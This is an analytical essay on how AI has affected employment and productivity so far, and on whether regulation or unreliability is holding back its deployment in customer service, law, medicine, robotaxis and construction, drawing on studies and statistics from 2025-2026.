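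Firms that use AI seem more inclined to retrain workers than to lay them off. Barr cites a New York Fed survey in which some of these firms reported layoffs or reduced hiring plans, but a much larger share planned to retrain their staff.

### Young workers and programmers

AI may affect hiring before it affects people who already have jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Its first version found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline.

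Danish records cast doubt on the idea that AI is replacing beginners because they may do more of the routine work it can take over. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI were replacing beginners directly, the workplaces that encouraged it should have cut back more. AI could still have reduced hiring indirectly, for example if firms lost business because their customers had started using AI.

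*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) examined American programmers of all ages. Programming jobs were still increasing, but their growth rate had almost halved, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Crane and Soto found that trouble in the industries that employ programmers didn't explain the slowdown, but something other than AI may have affected programmers in every industry at about the same time. The slowdown also began around the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do much less of a programmer's job than it can now, so AI is unlikely to be the whole cause.

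These groups are too small to have much effect on national employment. Tyler Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated in January 2026 that the US unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since late 2022 even if every lost job among young, highly exposed workers had left someone unemployed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too dismissive of the payroll data, but nobody has shown how much of the decline AI caused.

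### Customer service jobs

*US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that employment in 18 American occupations that the government considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Customer service representatives had some of the heaviest losses. Several of the 18 occupations had heavy losses for a second year, but the figures don't show how many of the jobs disappeared because of AI.

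In 2021 Yudkowsky said he could believe that companies would hand outsourced customer service to chatbots that did it worse. The lower ratings at Alibaba partly fit this, but the company judged the agent good enough to give to all its support workers the day after the trial ended.

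## Has AI raised productivity growth for whole economies?

AI has probably raised productivity growth a little in the United States, but the effect is too small to separate clearly from those of other causes. American output per hour has grown by about 2.5 percent a year since the start of 2023, roughly one percentage point faster than from 2005 to 2022. Federal Reserve economists think most of that improvement comes from causes that predate generative AI. The usual method for calculating AI's effect gives a range of less than 0.1 to a little over 1 percentage point a year over a decade, depending on how much work AI takes over.

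### What the US figures show

The table gives average annual growth in American businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | Labor productivity | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

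Productivity growth has recovered from the weak 2010s, but it has been no faster since 2019 than it was in the 1990s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised its estimates of labor productivity growth up to 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025. Growth was faster in 2024 than in 2025, even though people used AI for fewer work hours in 2024 than they do now. If AI were the main cause of the recovery, growth should have kept rising as people used it more.

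Productivity growth looks much stronger in the third quarter of 2026, but a single quarter is a poor guide. On December 8, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for that quarter from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. Productivity was only 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, and the Bureau warns that its third estimate for a quarter usually falls between 1.1 percentage points below its first estimate and 1.4 points above it.

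Productivity did better over the whole year at corporations outside finance, which produce about half of GDP, rising by 5.0 percent. That could be an early sign of AI, but this series is especially prone to revision. For 2025, the Bureau first reported productivity growth of 2.9 percent and then cut it to 2.1 percent.

Total factor productivity gives less reason for optimism. In 2025 it contributed 0.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth, while more capital per hour worked contributed 0.9 and a more skilled workforce 0.4. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) also adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, because a factory that runs its machines longer each week produces more without better technology. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, total factor productivity rose by 1.1 percent before this adjustment and fell by 0.4 percent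 after it. The fall may disappear in the next update, because these figures predate a revision that raised labor productivity growth in the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the United States has entered a lasting period of fast growth, like the one that began in the mid-1990s. With data through 2025, the probability was 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on total factor productivity.

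### The same AI in Europe

Workers in the euro area could use the same AI models as American workers, but their productivity barely changed between 2022 and 2025. Output per worker there fell by about 1 percent in 2023, was flat in 2024 and rose by less than 1 percent in 2025. Over the same three years, American output per hour rose by nearly 8 percent.

Europeans have been somewhat slower to adopt AI. About 20 percent of EU firms with ten or more employees used it in 2025, according to Eurostat. But the difference in adoption is too small to explain much of the gap in productivity growth, since AI assisted only a few percent of American work hours. Europe's energy prices also rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and many European firms kept workers they didn't need at the time. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the American improvement came from something specific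 to the United States, rather than from a technology available in both places.

### What caused the American pickup

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predated the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting gains eventually, and they think AI tools are already speeding up research. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

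The timing partly supports them. Output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. It has grown by about 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019 and about 2.5 percent a year since the start of 2023, which implies roughly 2 percent a year between those two dates. About half of the acceleration therefore came before many people used a chatbot at work. But the pandemic makes those earlier years hard to interpret, because businesses laid off many of their least productive workers in 2020, which raised average output per hour.

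The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) attributes productivity growth to investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment. Both can raise output per hour without improvements in technology.

Other economists give AI more credit. Imas (March 2026) wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to the official data had changed his mind, and that he now saw signs of AI in the data. In February 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the gains from AI were becoming visible. He estimated that productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, higher than the official figure even after revision.

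Bick, Blandin and Deming made a more direct estimate in November 2025. Workers told them how much time AI saved, and the answers added up to 1.6 percent of all American work hours. They calculated that this could have raised labor productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT came out, or a little under half a point a year. That would be nearly half of the pickup. But the estimate relies on workers knowing how much time they save, and METR's first trial showed that they can be badly wrong. Executives may make the same mistake, since Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that American executives perceive larger gains from AI than researchers can measure.

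If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information industry, which includes software publishing, telecoms and data centers, rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The industry's average since 2010 was 7.7 percent a year, so this was about 6 points faster than usual. Because the industry produces about 5.5 percent of GDP, the extra 6 points added about 0.3 points to national productivity growth.

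That is probably the best evidence for a visible effect, but it doesn't show that software workers are getting more done with AI. Data centers belong to the same industry, and they can earn much more rent with hardly any extra staff. Soto and colleagues looked at a wider group that also includes finance and professional services. Productivity in these highly exposed industries has grown faster than in the rest of the economy, but this was also true before generative AI, and by mid-2026 the gap had not clearly widened.

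### The standard calculation

Economists can also estimate AI's effect from the bottom up, by multiplying two numbers:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy's work that AI affects × average cost saving on that work

If AI makes 5 percent of all the work in an economy 10 percent cheaper, it frees 0.5 percent of the economy's resources to produce something else. The gain depends on both the share of work affected and the size of the savings, so even a very large improvement in a rare task adds little.

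The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of the work in the US economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that work within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. He also assumed that AI would save 27 percent of labor costs on those tasks, the average from two early trials in customer support and writing. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total cost saving is 14.4 percent.

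0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

AI would therefore raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. Allowing for extra investment, he expected GDP to be about 1 to 1.6 percent higher after ten years than without AI.

### Rerunning it with later evidence

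Acemoglu's estimate of how much work AI would affect now looks too low. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to build a costly system for each task. Thousands of firms can use the same language model for different tasks without building anything. By spring 2026, generative AI was already assisting 6.3 percent of American work hours, more than the 4.6 percent of work that Acemoglu expected AI to affect over the whole decade. The comparison is rough, because AI may do only a small part of the work in an assisted hour.

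His starting estimate of 20 percent was also cautious. It came from research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who found in 2023 that language models could speed up about half of all tasks once companies had built suitable software around them, such as coding agents.

The evidence for larger time savings is weaker. Microsoft's engineers merged 24 percent more pull requests with coding agents, equivalent to spending 19 percent less time on each one, which is below Acemoglu's 27 percent. Savings of 40 percent are possible if AI saves as much time on most tasks as it did in the writing trial. Savings of 60 percent would require AI to finish much of the work without help.

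| | Work affected | Labor cost saved | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| Use in spring 2026 | 6.3% | 27% | 0.9% | 0.09 points |
| Half of the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues identified | 25% | 27% | 3.6% | 0.35 points |
| The same, with larger savings | 25% | 40% | 5.3% | 0.5 points |
| Most of those tasks, done largely by AI | 40% | 60% | 12.8% | 1.2 points |

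The third and fourth rows seem the most reasonable for AI at about its present level, given a decade to spread. Other estimates are similar. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reran Acemoglu's calculation in 2024 with different readings of the evidence and got 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68. Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that its models could raise annual labor productivity growth by 1.8 points. It later cut this to about 1 point, after allowing for tasks the models fail at.

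An extra half a percentage point a year would raise American growth by about a quarter, which would matter a great deal to a finance ministry. But it is tiny compared with the 19 percent annual growth needed to double output in four years.

The formula can't produce growth of that kind under any assumptions. Even if AI did all human work for free, the gain would equal labor's share of costs, about 53 percent, or 4.4 percent a year over ten years. This is a limitation of the formula rather than a forecast, because the formula works only for small changes to an economy that otherwise stays the same. If machines could do all the work, people could build more machines, and output would no longer depend on the number of workers. AI could also speed up the research that makes machines better. Acemoglu left out such effects because he didn't expect them within ten years. His method is therefore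 useful for pre-AGI AI, but it can't show whether AGI would cause faster growth, because it rules that out by assumption.

### Delay while firms reorganize

Some economists think AI's productivity gains are coming but don't show up in the statistics yet. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth didn't speed up until the mid-1990s, about 15 years after IBM launched its personal computer. Electricity took even longer. American factories began switching to it in the 1890s, it overtook steam around 1920, and the change wasn't complete until the 1940s (Rinehart 2026).

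In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described one reason for the delay, which they called the *productivity J-curve*. For example, an insurer's 100 employees might settle 100,000 claims a year. In the first year, ten of them stop settling claims and redesign the process around AI. The insurer settles only 90,000 claims, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The redesign has lasting value, but statisticians treat reorganization and training as ordinary costs, not as investment, so the fall is overstated. Later the full staff settles 120,000 claims a year, and measured productivity jumps by a third. This jump is also overstated, because part of it is a return on the earlier work. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

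Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the unrecorded investment that went with computers and software would have raised the level of US total factor productivity by about 16 percent by 2017.

For the J-curve to hide one percentage point of growth today, though, American businesses would have to raise their unrecorded investment by about $250 billion each year, more than twice what customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. This could be happening, since firms that bought computers in the 1990s seem to have spent several times as much on reorganizing as on the computers themselves. But most firms that pay for AI still use it lightly, and those that haven't started to reorganize have no such investment to leave unrecorded. The J-curve therefore probably explains only a small part of the missing growth. A simpler kind of delay, in which most firms haven't yet tried very hard to use AI,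 fits the evidence better.

The computer precedent also shows that a boom is hard to recognize when it starts. The San Francisco Fed reran its model with data only up to 1997 and found that a lasting acceleration was increasingly likely but far from certain, although the boom was already under way. Then, as now, labor productivity gave a more optimistic picture than total factor productivity. Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, calls understanding such structural changes as they happen one of the most fundamental challenges for policymakers. So the weak evidence of 2026 doesn't rule out that a boom has begun.

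Even so, the computer boom was modest by the standards of the takeoff debate. American productivity grew 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004, less than two percentage points faster than in the slow years that followed.

### Mismeasurement

Alternatively, AI may already have produced large gains that the statistics miss. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, make the most detailed attempt to measure what might be missing. They estimate that US spending on computing to train and run AI models rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They also found that, over the same period, the lowest price of a model at a given level of performance on standard tests fell by about 94 percent a year, after allowing for newer models' longer answers. At that rate, a dollar bought about 16 times as much AI as it had a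 year before.

After adjusting for quality, they find that American AI production grew about 24-fold in each year. They calculate that these improvements would have raised real GDP by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if they had passed directly into final output. The 4-point boost would have more than doubled American growth.

Korinek and McKelvey present these numbers as an upper bound, and the true effect is almost certainly far smaller. One reason is that the answer depends heavily on which year's prices are used to value the extra AI. A rough reconstruction for 2025 shows this:

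| Prices used | Value of the increase in AI production | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $2,050 billion | 7% |
| 2025 | about $210 billion | 0.7% |

American statisticians average the growth rates calculated from the two sets of prices, which here gives nearly 4 points. The choice of prices hardly matters when they change by a few percent a year, but when they fall by 94 percent, most of the result comes from valuing the new output at the old prices, which almost nobody would have paid for so much of it. For example, a person who needs ten emails drafted gains little from being able to afford 160.

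Most AI is also an input to other products, so errors in measuring its price largely cancel out in GDP. Suppose a law firm buys $100 of AI and sells $1,000 of advice. The next year it gets 16 times as much AI for the same $100, but its advice is no better, cheaper or more plentiful. If statisticians miss the fall in AI prices, they understate both the AI company's output and the law firm's inputs by $1,500 at the old prices. Total GDP is still right, because it depends on the value of the advice. The error affects GDP only where AI is a final product, such as a consumer's subscription, an export or a model that a company builds as an investment.

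Statisticians could still miss improvements in the advice itself. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If the law firm passes its savings on to clients and nobody records the lower prices, measured output falls even though the firm gives the same amount of advice.

GDP also excludes consumer surplus by design, so it misses the benefit many people get from using chatbots for free. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had given Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in the previous year, only about 0.3 percent of GDP.

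Korinek and McKelvey argue that national accounts treat people as the source of all value and machines as passive equipment, which will make less sense if AI does more of the work. They don't claim that mismeasurement noticeably distorts GDP today. They propose measuring "AI GDP" as though all AI activity took place on an island that imports electricity and human labor and exports AI services. AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8 percent of US GDP.

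In Christiano's simple model, a takeoff is slow if AI output grows less than threefold a year and fast if it grows more. AI GDP grew about 2.4-fold a year in money terms, just under that threshold. Adjusted for quality, it grew about 27-fold. Neither measure values AI output by the human work it replaces, as Christiano's model does. The money figure is closer for now, because much of the extra capability goes to tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

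Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey think the two measures could converge quickly. Computers and the internet helped people work, so their effects were limited by how much people could do with them. AI could replace people instead. Buyers would then compare its price with wages, and the price might stop falling so fast. Growth that GDP had missed would then show up in it, perhaps abruptly, even if AI itself had improved steadily.

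### A small effect

The third explanation is that the statistics are roughly right and AI hasn't yet done much. If AI assists 6.3 percent of work hours and saves 27 percent of the time in them, it saves 1.7 percent of all work time. That saving has built up over nearly four years, and checking AI's output and bottlenecks use up part of it. The rest could easily add a few tenths of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is smaller than the usual revisions to the data.

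On this view, AI should have only a small effect on productivity because most people use it lightly. The effect could still grow quickly. At Acemoglu's estimated rate of cost savings, productivity rises by about 1.4 percent for each additional 10 percent of the economy's work that AI takes on.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | US labor productivity growth over the next few years | Other signs |
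|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rises above 3% a year | Total factor productivity speeds up too, first in software, finance and professional services |
| Mismeasurement | Stays near 2% | Physical counts, such as claims settled per worker, rise much faster than recorded output |
| Small effect | Drifts back toward 1.5–2% as the investment boom slows | More people use AI, but firms that use it don't pull ahead of those that don't |

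People who expect a delay disagree about its length. If AI took as long as personal computers did, the productivity boom would begin in the late 2030s. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects a delay of five to eight years because each new technology spreads faster than the last. Counting from ChatGPT's release, that would mean 2027 to 2030. Messer runs a company that sells AI to businesses. The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, put the gains "in the future" without giving a date, according to *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026).

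The evidence best fits a small effect so far, with larger gains delayed. Light use explains most of the gap between AI's impressive abilities and the ordinary productivity statistics, so there is no need to assume large gains that the statistics miss. The forecast for the next few years is much less certain, because coding agents became far more capable only in late 2025 and few other industries have anything comparable yet. If similar agents spread through finance, law and administration, productivity in those industries should start growing faster than in the rest of the economy by about 2028. If it doesn't, the case that larger gains are only delayed will be much weaker.

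## Is regulation or unreliability holding deployment back?

Regulation keeps AI out of some important work, but it explains only part of the gap between what AI can do and how much firms use it. Banks are among the most regulated businesses in the United States, yet they buy AI far more often than restaurants, which can use it largely as they please. AI's mistakes and the cost of catching them explain more of the gap, as does the time firms need to reorganize.

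### The claim that the economy rejects improvement

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that people had built an economy that "rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness". His example was e-gold, an online currency that US prosecutors had shut down. A 10 percent better version would still have been illegal, so the next success had to be Bitcoin, which regulators couldn't easily stop. He thought regulation accounted for most of the cost of airplanes and medical technology, and that building houses was practically illegal. On this view, a somewhat better AI would change little in these industries.

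In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he blamed slow adoption and bureaucracy inside companies as well as law. He later pointed out that nobody had built new cities with fences and electronic gates for cars that could almost drive themselves, even though the technology existed.

In his 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado made a similar case industry by industry. In housing, he blamed local land-use rules and noted that real estate agents still charged a commission of nearly 6 percent despite the internet. Anyone building a power line or a solar farm on federal land faced years of permits and lawsuits. In transportation, the Biden administration had opposed smaller crews on freight trains. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what he called industry dysfunction. The only industry he was certain AI would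 disrupt was media, which is perhaps 2 percent of the world economy.

Dourado's examples are good, but the industries he examined (real estate, construction, health care, transportation, utilities and mining) produce only about a third of US GDP. He did not examine software, which became AI's biggest success, even though he called GitHub Copilot his favorite AI tool.

### Shulman's survey of the economy

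Shulman rejected the idea that regulation "strangles all big GDP boosts". In Shulman and Yudkowsky, he went through the US government's breakdown of GDP by industry and asked what would stop AI in each.

| Industry | Rough size | Main limit, according to Shulman |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | Which tasks robots can do cheaply enough |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | Little in sales and management |
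| Restaurants, groceries and hotels | About $1 trillion | Mostly cost, since the law permits most uses |
| Software | Nearly $500 billion | Almost no regulation |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Accident rates |
| Warehouses | Hundreds of billions | The robots' software |
| Construction | Hundreds of billions | Rules on what people may build |
| Health care and law | Not given | Licensing |

He argued that even in the licensed professions, a doctor or lawyer could simply pass on the machine's advice and serve many more people. He thought very capable chatbots could more than double GDP, even allowing for *Baumol effects*, in which industries that don't improve take up a growing share of spending.

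If regulation stopped all growth in a third of the economy, the other two-thirds would have to grow by nearly 30 percent a year to reach the 19 percent annual growth of Christiano's four-year doubling. If Baumol effects shrank the growing industries' share of the economy to half, those industries would have to grow by 38 percent a year. AI could therefore still cause a boom if regulation held back a few industries, but it would have to speed up growth enormously in the rest.

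Yudkowsky thought the survey was too optimistic, and complained that the method didn't specify how much disaster to allow for. He thought the same reasoning in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would let companies build vaccine factories and sell Covid vaccines long before American regulators approved them. Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of industries, and that he had correctly bet on historically fast vaccine approval. He also admitted losing an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic.

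Christiano also thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build more factories, robots and solar panels. Yudkowsky replied that developed countries tend to make the same mistakes, such as restricting immigration. China is the best evidence for Christiano's view. It installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and by October 2025 the Chinese company Baidu was providing about 250,000 driverless taxi rides a week.

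Christiano also answered that deployment gets faster as AI improves. Weak AI is slow to deploy because people have to rearrange their work around it, whereas an AI as capable as a person could learn the job as a new employee does. Shulman added that later systems could help manage their own introduction. Yudkowsky objected that a law against building houses still applies when AI does the building.

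### How to tell the explanations apart

Even where the law allows it, using AI for a task pays only if

labor saved > cost of checking + (chance of an uncaught error × cost of that error)

Suppose AI saves a firm $50 of labor on each letter, and checking the letter costs $10. The AI makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of letters and the checker catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, so 0.5 percent of letters go out with one. If each missed mistake costs the firm $200, the average loss is $1 per letter and the firm gains $39. If each costs $20,000, the average loss is $100 and the firm loses $60 per letter by using AI.

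If regulation is the main thing limiting deployment, we would expect AI to bring large gains where the law is permissive and small gains elsewhere. If the main limit is unreliability, we would expect firms to use AI where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, regardless of how permissive the law is.

| Work | Legal barriers to AI | How easily people catch mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Low | Easily, by running tests |
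| Customer service | Low | Fairly easily, but often after the customer has noticed |
| Everyday translation | Low | With difficulty, if the reader knows only one of the languages |
| Law | High without a lawyer, low with one | Easily for citations, less so for judgment |
| Medicine | High without a doctor, lower with one | Often slowly, after harm has begun |
| Driving | High, and different in each place | Too late, unless the car catches them itself |
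| Construction | High for what people may build | Easily on paper, expensively on site |

AI's success in software fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right. The most useful cases are ones where the explanations predict different outcomes, such as a lightly regulated business where mistakes do serious harm, or a regulated profession where mistakes are easy to catch.

### Lightly regulated work

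Some restaurants and shops have dropped or reconsidered automation without a regulator forcing them to, which counts against the view that regulation is holding deployment back. McDonald's ended a trial of automated order-taking at more than 100 drive-throughs in 2024, after customers had posted videos of its mistakes. Taco Bell, which had put voice AI in more than 500 drive-throughs, said in August 2025 that it was reconsidering where to use it. Shulman had mentioned Amazon's cashierless shops as an example of what the law permitted, but Amazon removed that technology from its large American grocery stores in 2024.

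AI deployment has gone further in customer service. Revelio Labs, which analyzes workforce data, reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. After a decade of growth, that is a real decline, but a modest one for work that is mostly talking and typing. Alibaba's AI agent finished only about a third of its chats without human help. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 people, then started hiring human agents again in 2025 because quality had suffered. Firms in this industry have been free to automate and have mostly kept people for the harder cases.

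Translation provides evidence for both sides. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought "universal translators that finally work" might be an early success because translation is lightly regulated. Shulman thought they could create hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year by making it easier to hire people abroad. AI now handles everyday translation well. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that machine translation had kept the United States from adding about 28,000 translator jobs by 2023.

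Cheaper translation can also increase trade. When eBay improved its machine translation in 2014, American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 10.9 percent, according to a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu. But Yudkowsky mainly argued that trade and migration face many barriers besides language. A worker in Peru who can now talk easily to an employer in Texas still needs a visa to work there. Unreliability no longer holds back most everyday use of machine translation, but law still limits the larger economic gain.

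### Law and medicine

Licensing alone has not kept AI out of law. Large professional firms are among the heaviest adopters, and Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, passed $100 million in annualized revenue in August 2025. As Shulman largely predicted, lawyers remain responsible for the work while AI does part of it.

Mistakes limit how much lawyers can use AI. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that leading AI legal research tools gave false information on 17 to 33 percent of test questions. By November 2025, Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases involving material that AI had made up, such as citations to nonexistent rulings. A lawyer can check a citation in a minute, but finding out whether a memo has overlooked an important argument takes much longer, so AI saves less time on harder work.

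Medicine best supports Yudkowsky and Dourado's argument about regulation. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and most places let only licensed clinicians prescribe drugs. But the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, mostly for reading medical images. A doctor usually reads the image too, which improves safety but means the devices save little labor.

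Doctors need no special approval to use AI that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes, so this use is a good test of whether regulation is holding AI back. In a randomized trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in late 2025, one such tool cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10 percent compared with doctors who had none. Another tool had no clear effect. The gains in medicine have been small even where the law allows AI, partly because doctors have to read and correct what it writes.

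Utah is testing AI prescribing with less involvement from doctors. The state lets one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that Utah had also approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

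These numbers allow only a limited safety check. If reviewers find no serious mistakes in *n* cases, they can be about 95 percent sure that the true rate of serious mistakes is below 3/*n*, which is 3 percent for 100 patients and 0.6 percent for 500. That may be good enough for an acne cream, but Utah would need many thousands of cases for a drug that could kill someone. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether a doctor is still checking the AI's work because the regulator is cautious or because the AI is unreliable.

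### Robotaxis

Yudkowsky chose self-driving cars as his example of a technology that regulators would hold up, while Christiano expected them to be common well before AGI. Five years later, neither description quite fits. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas by October 2026 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). But it had only about 4,000 cars, roughly one for every 70,000 vehicles on American roads.

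Waymo's driverless cars seem to be safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, compared them with people driving in the same four cities. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

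Waymo's advantage varied by city. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower overall, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate of 82 percent, reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). *Rise of the machines*, a paper by IIHS researchers, reports that the cars were 91 percent less likely to hit another vehicle from behind.

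A good safety record hasn't been enough to get robotaxis deployed everywhere. Opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions kept Waymo out of New York City (Popa 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College claimed that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars, then retracted the study. Their revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62 percent fewer injury crashes, according to Nessen (2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The team's leader, a former city traffic commissioner, said there were "still problems".

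The governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalized robotaxis after objections from a union of 70,000 drivers, the first of its kind in the country (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Minneapolis has considered making companies pay a human monitor to sit in each car (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). That rule would remove most of the saving from not having a driver. This is the kind of resistance Yudkowsky had in mind, and better technology won't necessarily overcome it.

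In California, where regulators allow Waymo to operate, the company gave 1.5 million rides in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026). At an assumed $20 a ride, that rate would bring in about $370 million a year, a tiny part of the hundreds of billions of dollars Shulman saw in driving.

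Permission was probably not the only limit on Waymo in California, because the cars it already had there were not busy. Rides fell by 3 percent from the second quarter to the third, and in the third quarter the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Some of those miles may have been preparation for new areas, since the state approved a large expansion in August. Waymo had also stopped driving on freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Its remote staff helped a car about once every 200 miles. Hubbard finds that this rate didn't improve between the second and third quarters, so the need for help grows with every mile driven, including empty ones.

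Deployment also depends on money and manufacturing. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion of debt (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly hopes to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). That would mean doubling its fleet in little more than two months. A robotaxi company has to buy, equip, clean and charge every car, so it can't expand as fast as software, which can reach a million new users in a day.

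### Construction

Construction is so hard to improve that its productivity has fallen for decades. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per American construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Land-use rules explain why cities build too few homes, as Dourado argued, but they don't fully explain why each home takes so much labor.

AI can help with some of the paperwork. After fires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles in January 2025, California offered local governments AI software that checks building plans against the rules. But a faster check doesn't let anyone build apartments where the law allows only houses. Even without land-use rules, builders would still need electricians and roofers, because the AI of 2026 deals mainly with text, images and code and can't do much of the work on site. For physical work, the main obstacle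 is often that nobody has built a robot that is cheap and capable enough, as Shulman said of manufacturing.

### Tests on paid work

Researchers can measure reliability directly by giving AI work that customers pay people to do. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a person about 11 hours. Human judges found that a reasonable client would accept the best agent's work on only 2.5 percent of projects. Much of the rejected work was incomplete or of poor quality.

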